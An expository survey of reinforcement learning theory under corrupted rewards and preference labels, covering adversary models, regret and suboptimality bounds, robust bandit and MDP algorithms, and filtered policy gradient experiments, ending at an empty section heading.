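# Robustness of reinforcement learning to corrupted rewards, and why its guarantees do not transfer directly to preference feedback

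## Rewards, preferences and models of corrupted data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, uses rewards to learn how to act. At each step, the learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number as its reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The learner aims to maximise its total reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two behaviours they prefer, and the learner trains on a reward inferred from their answers. Developers of large language models use RLHF for fine-tuning.

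Rewards and preference labels can both be false. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, mention click fraud and fake ratings. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, are concerned about people who deliberately manipulate preference labels. Corruption is any change to the learner's data that makes it differ from what the true environment or an honest annotator would have produced. Over the past decade, theorists have proved for a growing list of algorithms that a bounded amount of corruption can cause only a bounded loss. Most of these theorems apply to learners that receive numerical rewards. Whether similar guarantees hold for learners that receive comparisons depends on the exact definitions of loss, corruption and data quality.

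### Decision processes, policies and values

The standard model of the task is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). The learner acts in episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step it sees a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward with mean r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the mean reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier steps. A policy π is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and the value V(π) is the expected total reward per episode under π.

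For example, a delivery robot with H = 2 starts at a depot, where it can choose the road or the park. The road always leads to the customer's street, where a delivery earns a reward of 0.6. With probability 0.9, the park leads to an open gate, where a delivery earns 0.8. Otherwise it leads to a locked gate, where the robot earns nothing. The first step gives no reward on either route. The road policy has value 0.6 and the park policy has value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the park is the better choice.

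That calculation worked backwards, from the value of each place at the last step to the value of each choice at the depot. In general, the action value Q(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The Bellman operator is the rule that computes current action values from next-step values, and algorithms that apply it from the last step to the first are called value iteration.

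The robot has five combinations of state and action, few enough for a table. Realistic problems have far too many, and proofs then need some structure. Most of the theorems assume a linear MDP, the setting that Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan analysed in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019). Every state–action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d features, which the learner knows, and

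P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)  and  r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ,

where the learner knows neither μ nor θ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add zero-mean noise to the reward and fix the scale: φ has length at most 1, and the unknown parameters have size at most √d. What makes the assumption so convenient is that the action values of every policy are then linear in φ too, so the learner can estimate them by linear regression. A table is the special case with one feature per state–action pair, which gives d = 5 for the robot.

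Linearity is still a demanding assumption, because someone has to supply features under which the environment is exactly linear. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) allows nonlinear function classes, but still requires the class to contain the true action values and to be closed under the Bellman operator.

An online learner chooses its own actions in each episode, and its mistakes count against it as it makes them. An offline learner has to produce a policy from a fixed dataset that somebody else collected, without trying any actions itself. This difference matters a lot when data is corrupted, because only an online learner can go back and collect more data on an action it has seen too little of.

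### Regret and the suboptimality gap

Offline work measures failure by the suboptimality gap, V(π̃) − V(π̂), where π̂ is the learned policy and π̃ is a comparison policy. The comparison policy is often the best one, though Zhang and colleagues let it be any policy at all. Online work adds up the losses over K episodes:

Regret = [V(π⋆) − V(π₁)] + [V(π⋆) − V(π₂)] + … + [V(π⋆) − V(π_K)],

with π⋆ the best policy and π_k the policy that the learner plays in episode k. A robot that settles on the road for good has a suboptimality gap of 0.12. One that takes the road a hundred times and the park ever after has a regret of 12. Regret divided by K is the average gap per episode, which is how one compares the two kinds of theorem.

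Both quantities use the true reward. Suppose an attacker rewrites the robot's log so that road deliveries appear to earn 0.9. A learner that treats the logged rewards as true picks the road. Its gap is zero when measured by the logged rewards, but it loses 0.12 per trip when measured by the true ones. A definition that used the corrupted rewards would rate this learner as optimal even though the attack had succeeded. Di and Gu therefore evaluate regret on what they call clean rewards, and Ye and colleagues evaluate the learned policy in the uncorrupted MDP. Nobody can compute either number from the learner's data, because the data do not include the true rewards. Both are used in proofs, and in experiments where the researcher knows the clean rewards but withholds them from the learner.

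In the online setting, *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) defines regret slightly differently, comparing the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode's environment, corrupted or not. It then bounds this regret by the regret in the uncorrupted environment plus CH, where C is the number of corrupted episodes and H is the number of steps in each episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no episode can add more than H to the regret. The rest of the analysis, too, uses only the true environment.

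### Two ways of counting corruption

One convention is to measure corruption by the number of false samples. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, an adversary may replace a fraction ε of the records in a dataset with arbitrary ones. A false reward of one million counts the same toward that fraction as a false reward of one.

The other convention gives the adversary a budget C for the total size of its changes. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced it in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state and one-step episodes. Their C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's reward. Di and Gu sum only the changes to rewards that the learner sees, so the same attack can have a smaller C in their paper.

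Ye and colleagues, who write ζ for the budget, let the adversary tamper with next states as well as rewards during data collection. Changing one next state alters everything later in the trajectory, so it is impossible to tell which difference came from which act of tampering. They therefore add up how far the corruption shifts the output of the Bellman operator at each step. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the adversary act only after data collection ends.

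Converting between a fraction and a budget is simple when every change has size one. With n episodes of H steps there are nH samples, and Ye and colleagues set ε = ζ/(nH). For 10,000 episodes of 5 steps, a budget of 500 corresponds to 500/50,000, or 1 per cent. When changes have other sizes the two measures come apart:

| Attack on 50,000 step rewards | Fraction ε of samples | Budget C (total size) | Episodes affected |
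|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rewards, each changed by 1 | 1% | 500 | 100 to 500 |
| 5,000 rewards, each changed by 0.1 | 10% | 500 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| 50,000 rewards, each changed by 0.01 | 100% | 500 | 10,000 |
| 500 rewards, each changed by 1,000 | 1% | 500,000 | 100 to 500 |

A theorem stated for ε gives no guarantee when every reward is shifted slightly, even though the total corruption C may be small. A theorem stated for C can still be useful against a few very large corruptions if the learner knows the range of uncorrupted rewards and clips observed rewards to that range. Di and Gu point out that clipping in their setting limits the effective change in any round to 4, and so changes their bound only by a constant factor.

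If the corrupted fraction ε stays fixed while the number of episodes K grows, the corruption budget C grows in proportion to K. A regret bound with an additive C term then allows an average loss of order ε per episode, however large K becomes.

### Noise, and what the adversary knows

Random noise is the mildest problem. The robot may earn 0.7 at the open gate one day and 0.9 the next, but errors with mean zero cancel as data accumulate. The average of n noisy measurements of a d-dimensional quantity has an error of order √(d/n), which tends to zero as n grows. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why corruption is worse in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019). Take two Gaussian distributions whose means lie a distance of order ε apart. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can add bad points to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No estimator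 can then tell which mean is the true one, even with unlimited data, so an error of order ε is unavoidable.

What an adversary can do depends on what it knows when it acts. In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, the data come from the mixture (1 − ε)X + εN, where X is the true distribution and N is any distribution the adversary chooses. The adversary commits to N before any data exist, and it can only add bad points. It also doesn't control how many there are. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) explains, their expected number is εn, but the actual number varies and can be higher. The oblivious adversary in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) has more freedom because its bad points need not be independent of one another, but it must also commit in advance. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects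 the finished sample and replaces up to εn points of its choice with arbitrary ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that this is harder to withstand than Huber's model because the adversary sees the sample first and can remove good points as well as add bad ones.

To illustrate the differences, suppose the robot's log records 1,000 trips, 950 by road and 50 through the park, and 45 of the 50 park trips ended at an open gate. If ε is 1 per cent, up to ten of the recorded trips may be false.

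- Clerical errors that strike trips at random will touch a park trip about once in every two such logs, and do no harm to speak of.
- An adversary that commits in advance can still aim. It resolves to zero out every fifth park trip, and the average park reward falls from 0.72 to about 0.58.
- An adversary that reads the log first zeroes out ten park trips that went well. The average falls to 0.56.

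In the last two cases, the park's average reward falls below the road's 0.6, so a learner that compares averages chooses the road. Nearly all the damage here came from the adversary's ability to choose which entries to corrupt, and letting it read the log first added little.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that any algorithm that copes with an adversary committed in advance can also cope with the corresponding adversary that inspects the data, if it is run on a random part of a larger sample. In their theorem the larger sample grows as n⁴, so if the original algorithm needs a thousand points, the guarantee requires on the order of a trillion. Some increase is unavoidable. For testing the mean of a Gaussian, Canonne, Hopkins and others had already shown that n points suffice against an adversary that commits in advance and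 adds points, while about n^(4/3) are necessary against one that looks at the data first. Blanc and Valiant's theorem also assumes that samples are drawn independently from one distribution. It does not cover online learning, where past data determine what the learner samples next, so the distinction between the two adversaries remains just as important there.

The usual terms there are weak and strong. As Di and Gu describe it, a weak adversary fixes its change for every possible action before the learner draws one, while a strong adversary decides after seeing the drawn action and its clean reward. It can therefore leave rewards unchanged for a long time and use its whole budget on the rounds when a rare action is drawn. The adversary of Lykouris and colleagues knows the learner's randomised policy and the whole history, but must act before the episode begins.

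Some papers use Huber's name for strong contamination, in which the attacker can inspect the data before changing it. Zhang and colleagues place their work under "Huber's contamination model", and Mandal and colleagues describe a "Huber contamination model of human preferences", but both allow this stronger attacker. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, use the same kind of attacker and call it strong contamination. The loose naming doesn't invalidate the theorems, which hold against a more capable adversary than the label suggests. However, a method whose proof covers only Huber's original mixture cannot replace the methods in these papers.

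### Coverage

If half of the robot's 1,000 trips had gone through the park, the same ten lies would have moved the park's average only from 0.72 to about 0.70, and the learner would still have chosen correctly. What protects an offline learner is the amount of data on the choices that matter, and the theory expresses this through the feature covariance matrix

Σ = E[φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ],

an average over the state–action pairs in the clean data. For any direction w in feature space, wᵀΣw measures how much data lies along w.

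Uniform coverage with constant ξ requires wᵀΣw ≥ ξ for every w of length one, which means that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at least ξ. Since features have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d. In the tabular case, Σ is diagonal and ξ is the share of the rarest state–action pair. In the original log, that pair is a delivery at the locked gate, with 5 records out of 2,000, so ξ = 0.0025, compared with a maximum of 1/d = 0.2. Sending half the trips through the park raises ξ to 0.025. The condition is unreasonable in that it requires ample data about the locked gate, even though no good policy chooses to go there.

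The relative condition number asks for less. It compares the dataset only with the policy π̃ against which one wants to measure the learner:

κ = the largest value, over all directions w, of (wᵀΣ̃w) / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ̃ is the covariance matrix of the features that π̃ visits. A direction that neither the policy nor the data touch counts as zero. With a table, κ is the largest ratio between how often π̃ visits a state–action pair and how often the data contain it. For the park policy it is 20 in the original log and 2 in the balanced one, and for the road policy it is about 1.05 in the original log. A finite κ is a form of partial coverage. It permits a guarantee relative to every policy that the data cover, and promises nothing relative to the others, which may include the best one.

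### Preference data

In preference data the learner never sees a reward. Each record consists of two trajectories, τ₀ and τ₁, and a label for the one that the annotator preferred. To get from labels back to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly all of this literature adopts the Bradley–Terry model:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)),  with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

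where r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Because only the difference enters the formula, the covariance matrix that governs reward estimation is that of feature differences between paired trajectories.

If an annotator compares a robot trip that earned 0.8 with one that earned 0.6, under the model they prefer the better trip only 55 per cent of the time. The other 45 per cent of labels are honest rather than corrupted, even though they favour the worse trip. This makes false preference labels hard to detect. A reward of 1,000 for one delivery is easy to spot, but a flipped label looks the same as an honest label for the worse trip.

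All label flips are the same size, so counting corrupted labels is equivalent to summing the sizes of the corruptions. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers an adversary that sees each clean label and may flip at most C labels over K episodes. Each episode has one label, so the corrupted fraction is at most C/K. Mandal and colleagues allow a stronger attacker, which may alter the label, either trajectory, or all three in up to εN of the N records. Changes to trajectories have no obvious unit of size, so they are easier to measure as a fraction of records than as a sum. The suboptimality gap still uses the true reward, which in this setting neither the learner nor anyone who reads the data has observed.

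### Robust oracles

Many proofs in this field rely on a robust oracle, an algorithm that a larger method calls as a black box. The proofs use only the oracle's guarantee that its output lies within a stated error of the truth even when part of the input is false. Zhang and colleagues build their offline algorithm around an oracle for linear regression. Under uniform coverage, the error in the oracle's coefficients has two parts, one that shrinks like 1/√N as the number N of samples grows, and one proportional to ε/ξ that remains however large N is. Replacing the oracle with a better robust regression improves the final bound without a new proof.

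An oracle can also be a complete algorithm, such as the corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning algorithm that Mandal and colleagues use. It returns either a policy and an estimate of its value (zero-order access), or these together with how the optimal value changes with the reward parameters (first-order access). Every oracle's guarantee depends on its input. The regression oracle of Zhang and colleagues requires a numerical target for each sample, at most a fraction ε of corrupted samples, and a linear relation in the rest. A preference dataset contains no numerical targets, so rewards must be derived from the comparisons before such an oracle can be used, and its guarantee does not cover errors in those rewards.

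## Learning by interaction while the feedback is being corrupted

An online learner chooses which data it sees next. A few false rewards at the start can do lasting damage by stopping the learner from collecting the data that would correct them.

### Bandits

The problem is easiest to study in a bandit with A actions, called arms. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one arm and sees a reward for that arm only. An arm's gap Δ is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and its own. A standard method, active arm elimination, pulls the arms in rotation and keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, with a width of about √(log T / n) after n pulls. Once an arm's interval lies below another's, the learner permanently drops that arm. With uncorrupted rewards, the learner pulls a bad arm about log(T)/Δ² times before dropping it, which adds about log(T)/Δ to the regret.

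In the delivery robot example, the two routes are arms, with the road worth 0.6 and the park 0.72. Suppose an adversary zeroes every park reward from the first trip. The road then appears better by 0.6, so if T is a million, the learner drops the park after about log(1,000,000)/0.6² ≈ 38 trips by each route. By then the adversary has changed the rewards by about 27 in total. The adversary can stop there, and the learner will still take the road for the rest of the million trips, losing about 120,000 in reward.

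*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* starts with a simple repair for the case where the corruption budget C is known. Corruption of total size C can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to the width of each confidence interval and never drops the best arm by mistake. However, somebody has to supply C, and the wider intervals increase regret even when nobody corrupts the rewards.

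The paper's main algorithm avoids both by running about log T copies of arm elimination in parallel. In each round the learner picks copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and only that copy records the reward. A copy that runs in one round out of C receives a total corruption of about 1 on average, however large C is, so it needs only a small logarithmic allowance for corruption. Copies that run more often learn faster, but an adversary can mislead them, so whenever a slower copy drops an arm, all the faster ones must drop it too.

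This approach takes longer to rule out a bad arm. The first copy slow enough to be safe needs about 1/Δ² pulls of that arm, which take C/Δ² rounds to collect, and the faster copies may be pulling it throughout those rounds. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is of order A·C·Σ(1/Δ), where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, turned this product into a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), never drops an arm completely. It works in epochs of rapidly growing length. Within an epoch it picks arms at random, in proportions that give each about 1/Δ̂² pulls, where Δ̂ is the arm's gap as estimated in the previous epoch. The adversary must choose its changes before the learner draws an arm, so an arm that gets a tenth of the pulls also gets about a tenth of the corruption.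 If corruption totals C_m over an epoch of N_m rounds, it moves every arm's average by at most about 2C_m/N_m, even for arms that the learner rarely pulls. A corrupted estimate affects the next epoch's schedule, but its influence fades as new data replace it.

The regret of BARBAR is of order A·C + Σ(1/Δ), again ignoring logarithms. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 for each of the nine bad ones, and C = 1,000, the layered algorithm's bound is 900,000 and BARBAR's is about 10,000. BARBAR can actually incur the factor A in front of C. If the adversary hides the best arm's advantage for one whole epoch, BARBAR pulls all the arms about equally in the next, roughly C times each. Gupta and colleagues show that the factor disappears if the learner knows C, the smallest gap, or the best arm's mean, but they left open whether it can be removed in general.

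No algorithm can guarantee a loss better than linear in C, even if it knows C in advance. To prove this, take two arms whose true rewards are always 0 and 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, so the expected corruption is C. During those rounds, the learner sees a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability from either arm. It can only guess which arm is better, so it picks the worse one about half the time and loses about C.

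This argument depends on measuring regret with the true rewards. If regret is measured with the corrupted rewards instead, Exp3, an algorithm designed for bandits whose rewards are adversarial throughout, has regret of order √T for any C. In the coin example, it loses heavily on the unchanged rounds, but its gains on the swapped rounds cancel that loss in the regret calculation. The meaning of a bound that grows more slowly than C therefore depends on how regret is defined.

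Researchers have extended the corrupted-bandit model to many related problems. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists earlier work on linear bandits and on duelling bandits, where the learner compares arms in pairs. It adds cascading bandits, where the learner shows a ranked list and observes clicks, but does not tighten the bounds above.

### Optimism and elimination in multi-step problems

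When episodes have several steps, the adversary can corrupt transitions as well as rewards, and the learner has to reach a state before it can learn anything there. Lykouris and colleagues gave the first regret guarantee in this setting, and they had to combine two approaches that each fail alone.

Most reinforcement learning theory relies on optimism. A typical algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), estimates rewards and transition probabilities and runs value iteration on the estimates. It adds a bonus of about H√(log T / N) to each action value, where N is the number of visits to that state–action pair. It then takes the action with the highest total. With clean data, the total for a good action is very unlikely to fall below its true value, so the learner cannot neglect a good action for long. Corruption removes this protection. If an adversary sends the robot to the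 locked gate on every early park trip, the total for the park soon falls below the value of the road. The robot then stops going through the park, so N stops growing and the false estimate stays uncorrected.

Elimination is safer in a bandit because the learner keeps sampling every arm that might still be best. In a multi-step problem, choosing evenly among the remaining actions can be extremely slow. For example, if a combination lock has 20 steps with two actions each, and only one sequence opens it, a learner that picks at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰ episodes, or once in a million. Until then it has seen no reward and has no grounds for ruling out any action. Lykouris and colleagues prove that plain elimination can have regret that is exponential in H.

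Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible actions, as elimination does, and is optimistic within the set. It runs about log T base learners, numbered from the fastest and most fragile to the slowest and most robust. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The most robust learner computes an upper and a lower bound on the value of every action in every state. For this episode only, it rules out any action whose upper bound lies below another action's lower bound.
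2. It passes the remaining actions to the next learner down, which computes its own bounds and narrows the set further, and so on to the most fragile learner. Each learner's recommended policy is optimistic, but only over the actions it received.
3. The episode starts under the most fragile learner's policy. At each step there is a small probability of handing control to a more robust learner, and control never passes back during the episode.
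4. The episode's data go to whichever learner was in control at the end.

The handovers in step 3 solve a problem that doesn't arise in bandits. A robust learner that always took the road would collect no data at the park gates, so it could not correct a fragile learner that went there. Handing over mid-episode lets the robust learner collect data in the states that the fragile one visits. The probabilities are low enough that learner ℓ receives at most about one episode in 2^ℓ. A learner with 2^ℓ ≥ C therefore receives about one corrupted episode on average, and with high probability at most a logarithmic number.

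Optimism creates a further difficulty. UCBVI stops choosing a bad action once the action's upper bound has dropped to the value of the best action. This doesn't prove that the action is bad, so it is too weak a basis for instructing another learner. Lykouris and colleagues therefore give each learner a second set of estimates, computed from all episodes. Learner ℓ adds 2^ℓ·H²/N to the bonus for these estimates, to allow for up to 2^ℓ corrupted episodes, and uses the tighter of its two bounds.

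For a table with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of order

(C + 1) · [ √(SAT) + AS(C + S) ],

times a polynomial in H and some logarithms, where C is the number of corrupted episodes and T the total number of steps. A measure of the gaps between actions can replace √(SAT) when it is smaller, and the bound then grows only logarithmically with T. The worst case has the form C√T + C². In a linear MDP it is worse, because C² is also multiplied by √T. The product C√T reflects the same delay as in the layered bandit algorithm. The first safe learner receives about one episode in C, and the fragile ones can go on making mistakes until it has enough data to stop them.

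### An additive bound, at a computational price

Lykouris and colleagues did not know whether the dependence on C could be additive, as it is for BARBAR. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) showed in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that it can be, by running BARBAR with every policy as an arm.

The learner can estimate every policy's value without playing each policy, because policies overlap and one real episode gives information about many of them. Playing each one would be infeasible, since even ten states, two actions and five steps give 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵. The algorithm stores every observed transition under its state–action pair and simulates a policy by chaining stored transitions together, using each at most once per policy. If the simulation runs out of stored transitions too often at some pair, the learner plays that policy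 for real. Doing so roughly doubles the data at that pair, so few policies need real play. The number of episodes needed to estimate every policy's value to within a given error then grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

The rest follows BARBAR. After each epoch, the algorithm groups policies by estimated gap and gives more episodes to the promising groups. If a group's estimates are not ready on schedule, the adversary must have changed the transitions a lot. The algorithm then discards that attempt and restarts it, and the proof counts the wasted episodes against the corruption budget.

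Chen and colleagues measure corruption by size, with a budget Cʳ for rewards and a separate budget Cᵖ for transitions. With T now counting episodes, their regret bound is

S²A^(3/2)H² · min{√H, √(SA)} · min{√T, 1/Δ}
+ S²A²H² · Cᵖ + SA · Cʳ + (Cᵖ)²/H + CᵖCʳ/H²,

up to constants and logarithms. Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best policy and a worse one. If the adversary corrupts only rewards, then Cᵖ = 0 and the bound has the form √T + C. If it also corrupts transitions, the form is √T + C². The square arises because an adversary can spoil the estimates of one epoch without being noticed and then force restart after restart in the next, during which the learner keeps relying on the spoiled estimates.

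The table compares these forms at T = 1,000,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on S, A and H. It assumes that each corrupted episode adds 1 to the budget, so the number of corrupted episodes equals the total size of the corruptions.

| Algorithm and attack | Form of the bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, rewards and transitions | C√T + C² | 10,100 | 110,000 | 2,000,000 |
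| Chen and colleagues, rewards and transitions | √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, rewards only | √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

If the reward per episode is at most 1, even a learner that receives no reward loses at most 1,000,000. At C = 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of episodes, neither of the bounds that cover corrupted transitions guarantees anything. The additive form is a real improvement only for smaller corruption budgets. At C = 100, for example, the improvement is tenfold.

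These figures also assume that the adversary acts before it sees which policy the learner has drawn. Random sampling no longer dilutes the corruption against a strong adversary, which sees the policy first. For that case, Chen and colleagues use a different algorithm, which eliminates policies using very wide confidence intervals. Its bound contains the square of Cʳ as well as that of Cᵖ.

Computation is the larger obstacle. The number of real episodes depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, but the learner has to simulate every policy, so the running time grows with the number of policies. For the small example above, that means 10¹⁵ simulations per epoch. Chen and colleagues left an efficient version as an open problem. Their result shows that the data contain enough information for an additive guarantee but does not give a practical method.

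### Removing the need to know C

An algorithm that knows C can simply widen its confidence intervals by the right amount. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to run such an algorithm without knowing C and lose almost nothing. Their method is a wrapper around a base algorithm, which can be any algorithm that meets the following conditions:

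- It takes as input an assumed corruption level θ, along with the number of rounds and a permitted failure probability.
- With high probability, its regret is at most R(t, θ) at every round t up to which the actual corruption has stayed within θ. If the corruption exceeds θ, it need not guarantee anything.
- R(t, θ) never decreases as t or θ grows, and is at least θ. For the main result it has the form √(β₁t) + β₂θ + β₃, where the β's do not depend on t or θ.

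The guarantee must hold at every round because the wrapper may stop a copy at any time. Lykouris and colleagues had already worked out a version of UCBVI with enlarged bonuses that satisfies the conditions in the tabular setting.

The wrapper runs several copies of the base algorithm, picking one at random in each round. Copy i is meant to handle total corruption up to 2^i, and the probability of picking a copy halves each time this level doubles. As with the layered algorithms, a copy that runs in an eighth of the rounds receives only about an eighth of the corruption, so it can use a θ of about 2^i/8. The halving and doubling cancel, so all the copies have nearly the same θ and nearly the same permitted regret.

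To determine which copies are reliable, the wrapper estimates the total reward each would have collected if it had always been picked. It does this by dividing the copy's actual total reward by the probability of picking it. If the estimate for a copy designed for little corruption is lower than that for a more robust copy by more than R and random variation can explain, the total corruption must exceed the lowest level among the remaining copies. The wrapper then drops the copy at that level and restarts with the others.

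Suppose T = 1,000,000 and the true C is 3,000. The wrapper starts at a level near √T, because assuming less corruption would not improve the worst case. Ignoring constants, its copies are designed for corruption levels of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, and they run in about a half, a quarter and an eighth of the rounds. Each has a θ of about 640 plus a logarithmic allowance. The third copy receives corruption of about 375, well within its θ. The first receives about 1,500, which exceeds its θ, so it has no guarantee. It does no harm and can stay as long as it earns as much as the third, and the test detects if it falls behind before the loss has grown large.

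Wei and colleagues obtain a regret of order √T + C in the tabular setting, with both rewards and transitions corrupted. At T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000 that is 2,000, where the two earlier bounds guaranteed nothing. The new bound improves on both in the worst case and matches a lower bound that Wu and others proved for learners that know C. The method is efficient whenever the base algorithm is. A more elaborate version replaces √T with 1/Δ when that is smaller, but it needs a single best policy and a fixed starting state. Lykouris and colleagues used a finer measure of the gaps, which is never larger than 1/Δ. Wei and colleagues left open whether a bound can combine that measure with the additive C.

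In linear MDPs, the wrapper works just as well, but good base algorithms are harder to find. The efficient one that Wei and colleagues use gives a regret bound of √((1 + C)T), or about 32,000 at the same values of T and C. They also reached √T + C, but only with a computationally inefficient base algorithm. A later approach to this problem gives less weight to uncertain samples.

The wrapper assumes that the adversary is weak, meaning it acts before the wrapper draws a copy, and that the learner can test its copies in the true environment. An offline learner cannot run these tests, and no offline method can adapt to an unknown ε in general.

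### Policy gradients when a fixed share of episodes is corrupted

When the corrupted fraction ε of episodes is fixed, C grows in proportion to T, so a bound with a C√T or C² term exceeds T once T is large enough. A bound of √T + C remains useful, but the version above applies to tabular problems with bounded rewards and an adversary that commits in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, studied a much stronger attacker. At each step, it sees the state, action, reward and next state before deciding whether to replace the reward and next state. It can corrupt up to a fraction ε of all episodes, and the false rewards can be arbitrarily large.

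They discount returns, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value. With mean rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Their lower bound is that for every algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best. The adversary can make two environments look the same, as with the two Gaussian distributions of Diakonikolas and Kane, even though no policy is good in both environments. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the unavoidable gap is 0.5 out of a maximum of 100.

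Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, without building a model of the environment. The linear form of the natural policy gradient (NPG) repeats three operations. It runs the current policy for M episodes and records one state–action pair from each, with an estimate of the return that followed. It fits a weight vector w to these estimates by linear regression on the features φ. Then it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η w·φ), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so that actions with a higher predicted return become more likely.

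The regression is the only place where false data can get in. Zhang and colleagues use a known result that bounds the gap of NPG by two terms. One shrinks like 1/√T as the number T of iterations grows. The other is the average, over iterations, of

√( 4Aκ · e / (1 − γ)³ ),

where e is the mean squared error of the regression in that iteration and κ is a relative condition number. If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, corrupting a fraction ε of the regression data adds a squared error of order ε. The square root turns this into √ε. Nor can the adversary do better by concentrating its attack on a few iterations, because the square root grows ever more slowly and an even spread does the most damage. Ordinary NPG, which nobody designed to be robust, therefore finds a policy whose gap is of order √ε.

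This fails when rewards are unbounded, because a single corrupted reward can shift the regression by any amount. Filtered policy gradient (FPG) replaces least squares with a robust regression algorithm called SEVER. SEVER fits the data, measures each point's pull on the fit, and finds the direction in which these pulls vary most. If they vary too much for clean data, it removes points with an extreme pull in that direction and fits again. The squared error of its fit is of order √ε, which becomes ε^(1/4) in the NPG bound because the bound takes the square root.

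| Guarantee | Order of the gap | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| NPG, false rewards between 0 and 1 | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| FPG, unbounded false rewards | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The table shows only how the bounds depend on ε. The FPG bound halves only when the corrupted fraction falls sixteenfold. Zhang and colleagues say that their upper and lower bounds do not match and ask what the best possible rate is. One advantage is that neither algorithm requires the value of ε, and another is that the NPG bound does not depend directly on the number of features d.

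Both results assume that the learner can start episodes from a reset distribution over states and actions. As with an offline dataset, κ measures how well this distribution covers the states that the best policy visits. If κ is small, the learner already starts in the right places and does not need to search for them, which removes the difficulty that made the combination lock hard. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that explores for itself by adding bonuses in directions that earlier policies rarely visited. Its gap is of order d²ε^(1/7), even when the algorithm's settings are chosen with knowledge of ε. At ε = 1 per cent, ε^(1/7) is about 0.52, and with ten features d² multiplies it by 100.

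They tested FPG in 2021 on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the learner controls a jointed body and usually has to make it move forwards. These tasks have continuous actions, and the learner used neural networks, so the assumptions of the theorems did not hold. They compared FPG with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a widely used relative of NPG, and implemented FPG as TRPO with SEVER built into its update step. The attacker controlled 1 per cent of episodes, in which it reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a factor δ. For each algorithm, the researchers chose the δ from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 that did the most harm.

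TRPO learned well on clean data and failed completely under attack in all six tasks. FPG did about as well as unattacked TRPO, with or without an attack. In one demonstration with δ = 100, a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards under TRPO and forwards under FPG. On the hardest task, a humanoid body, TRPO still learned when δ was 1, 2 or 4, which fits the theorem about bounded rewards. The filter caught a larger share of the false data as δ grew.

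The experiment supports the theory's explanation of why large rewards are dangerous and why filtering helps. It is weaker evidence of robustness in general, because each setting had only three random seeds and every attack had the same simple shape. Zhang and colleagues point out that finding the best attack on a deep reinforcement learning algorithm was an unsolved problem, so a better attack limited to the same 1 per cent of episodes might have done more damage to FPG.

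## Robust regression inside offline value iteration

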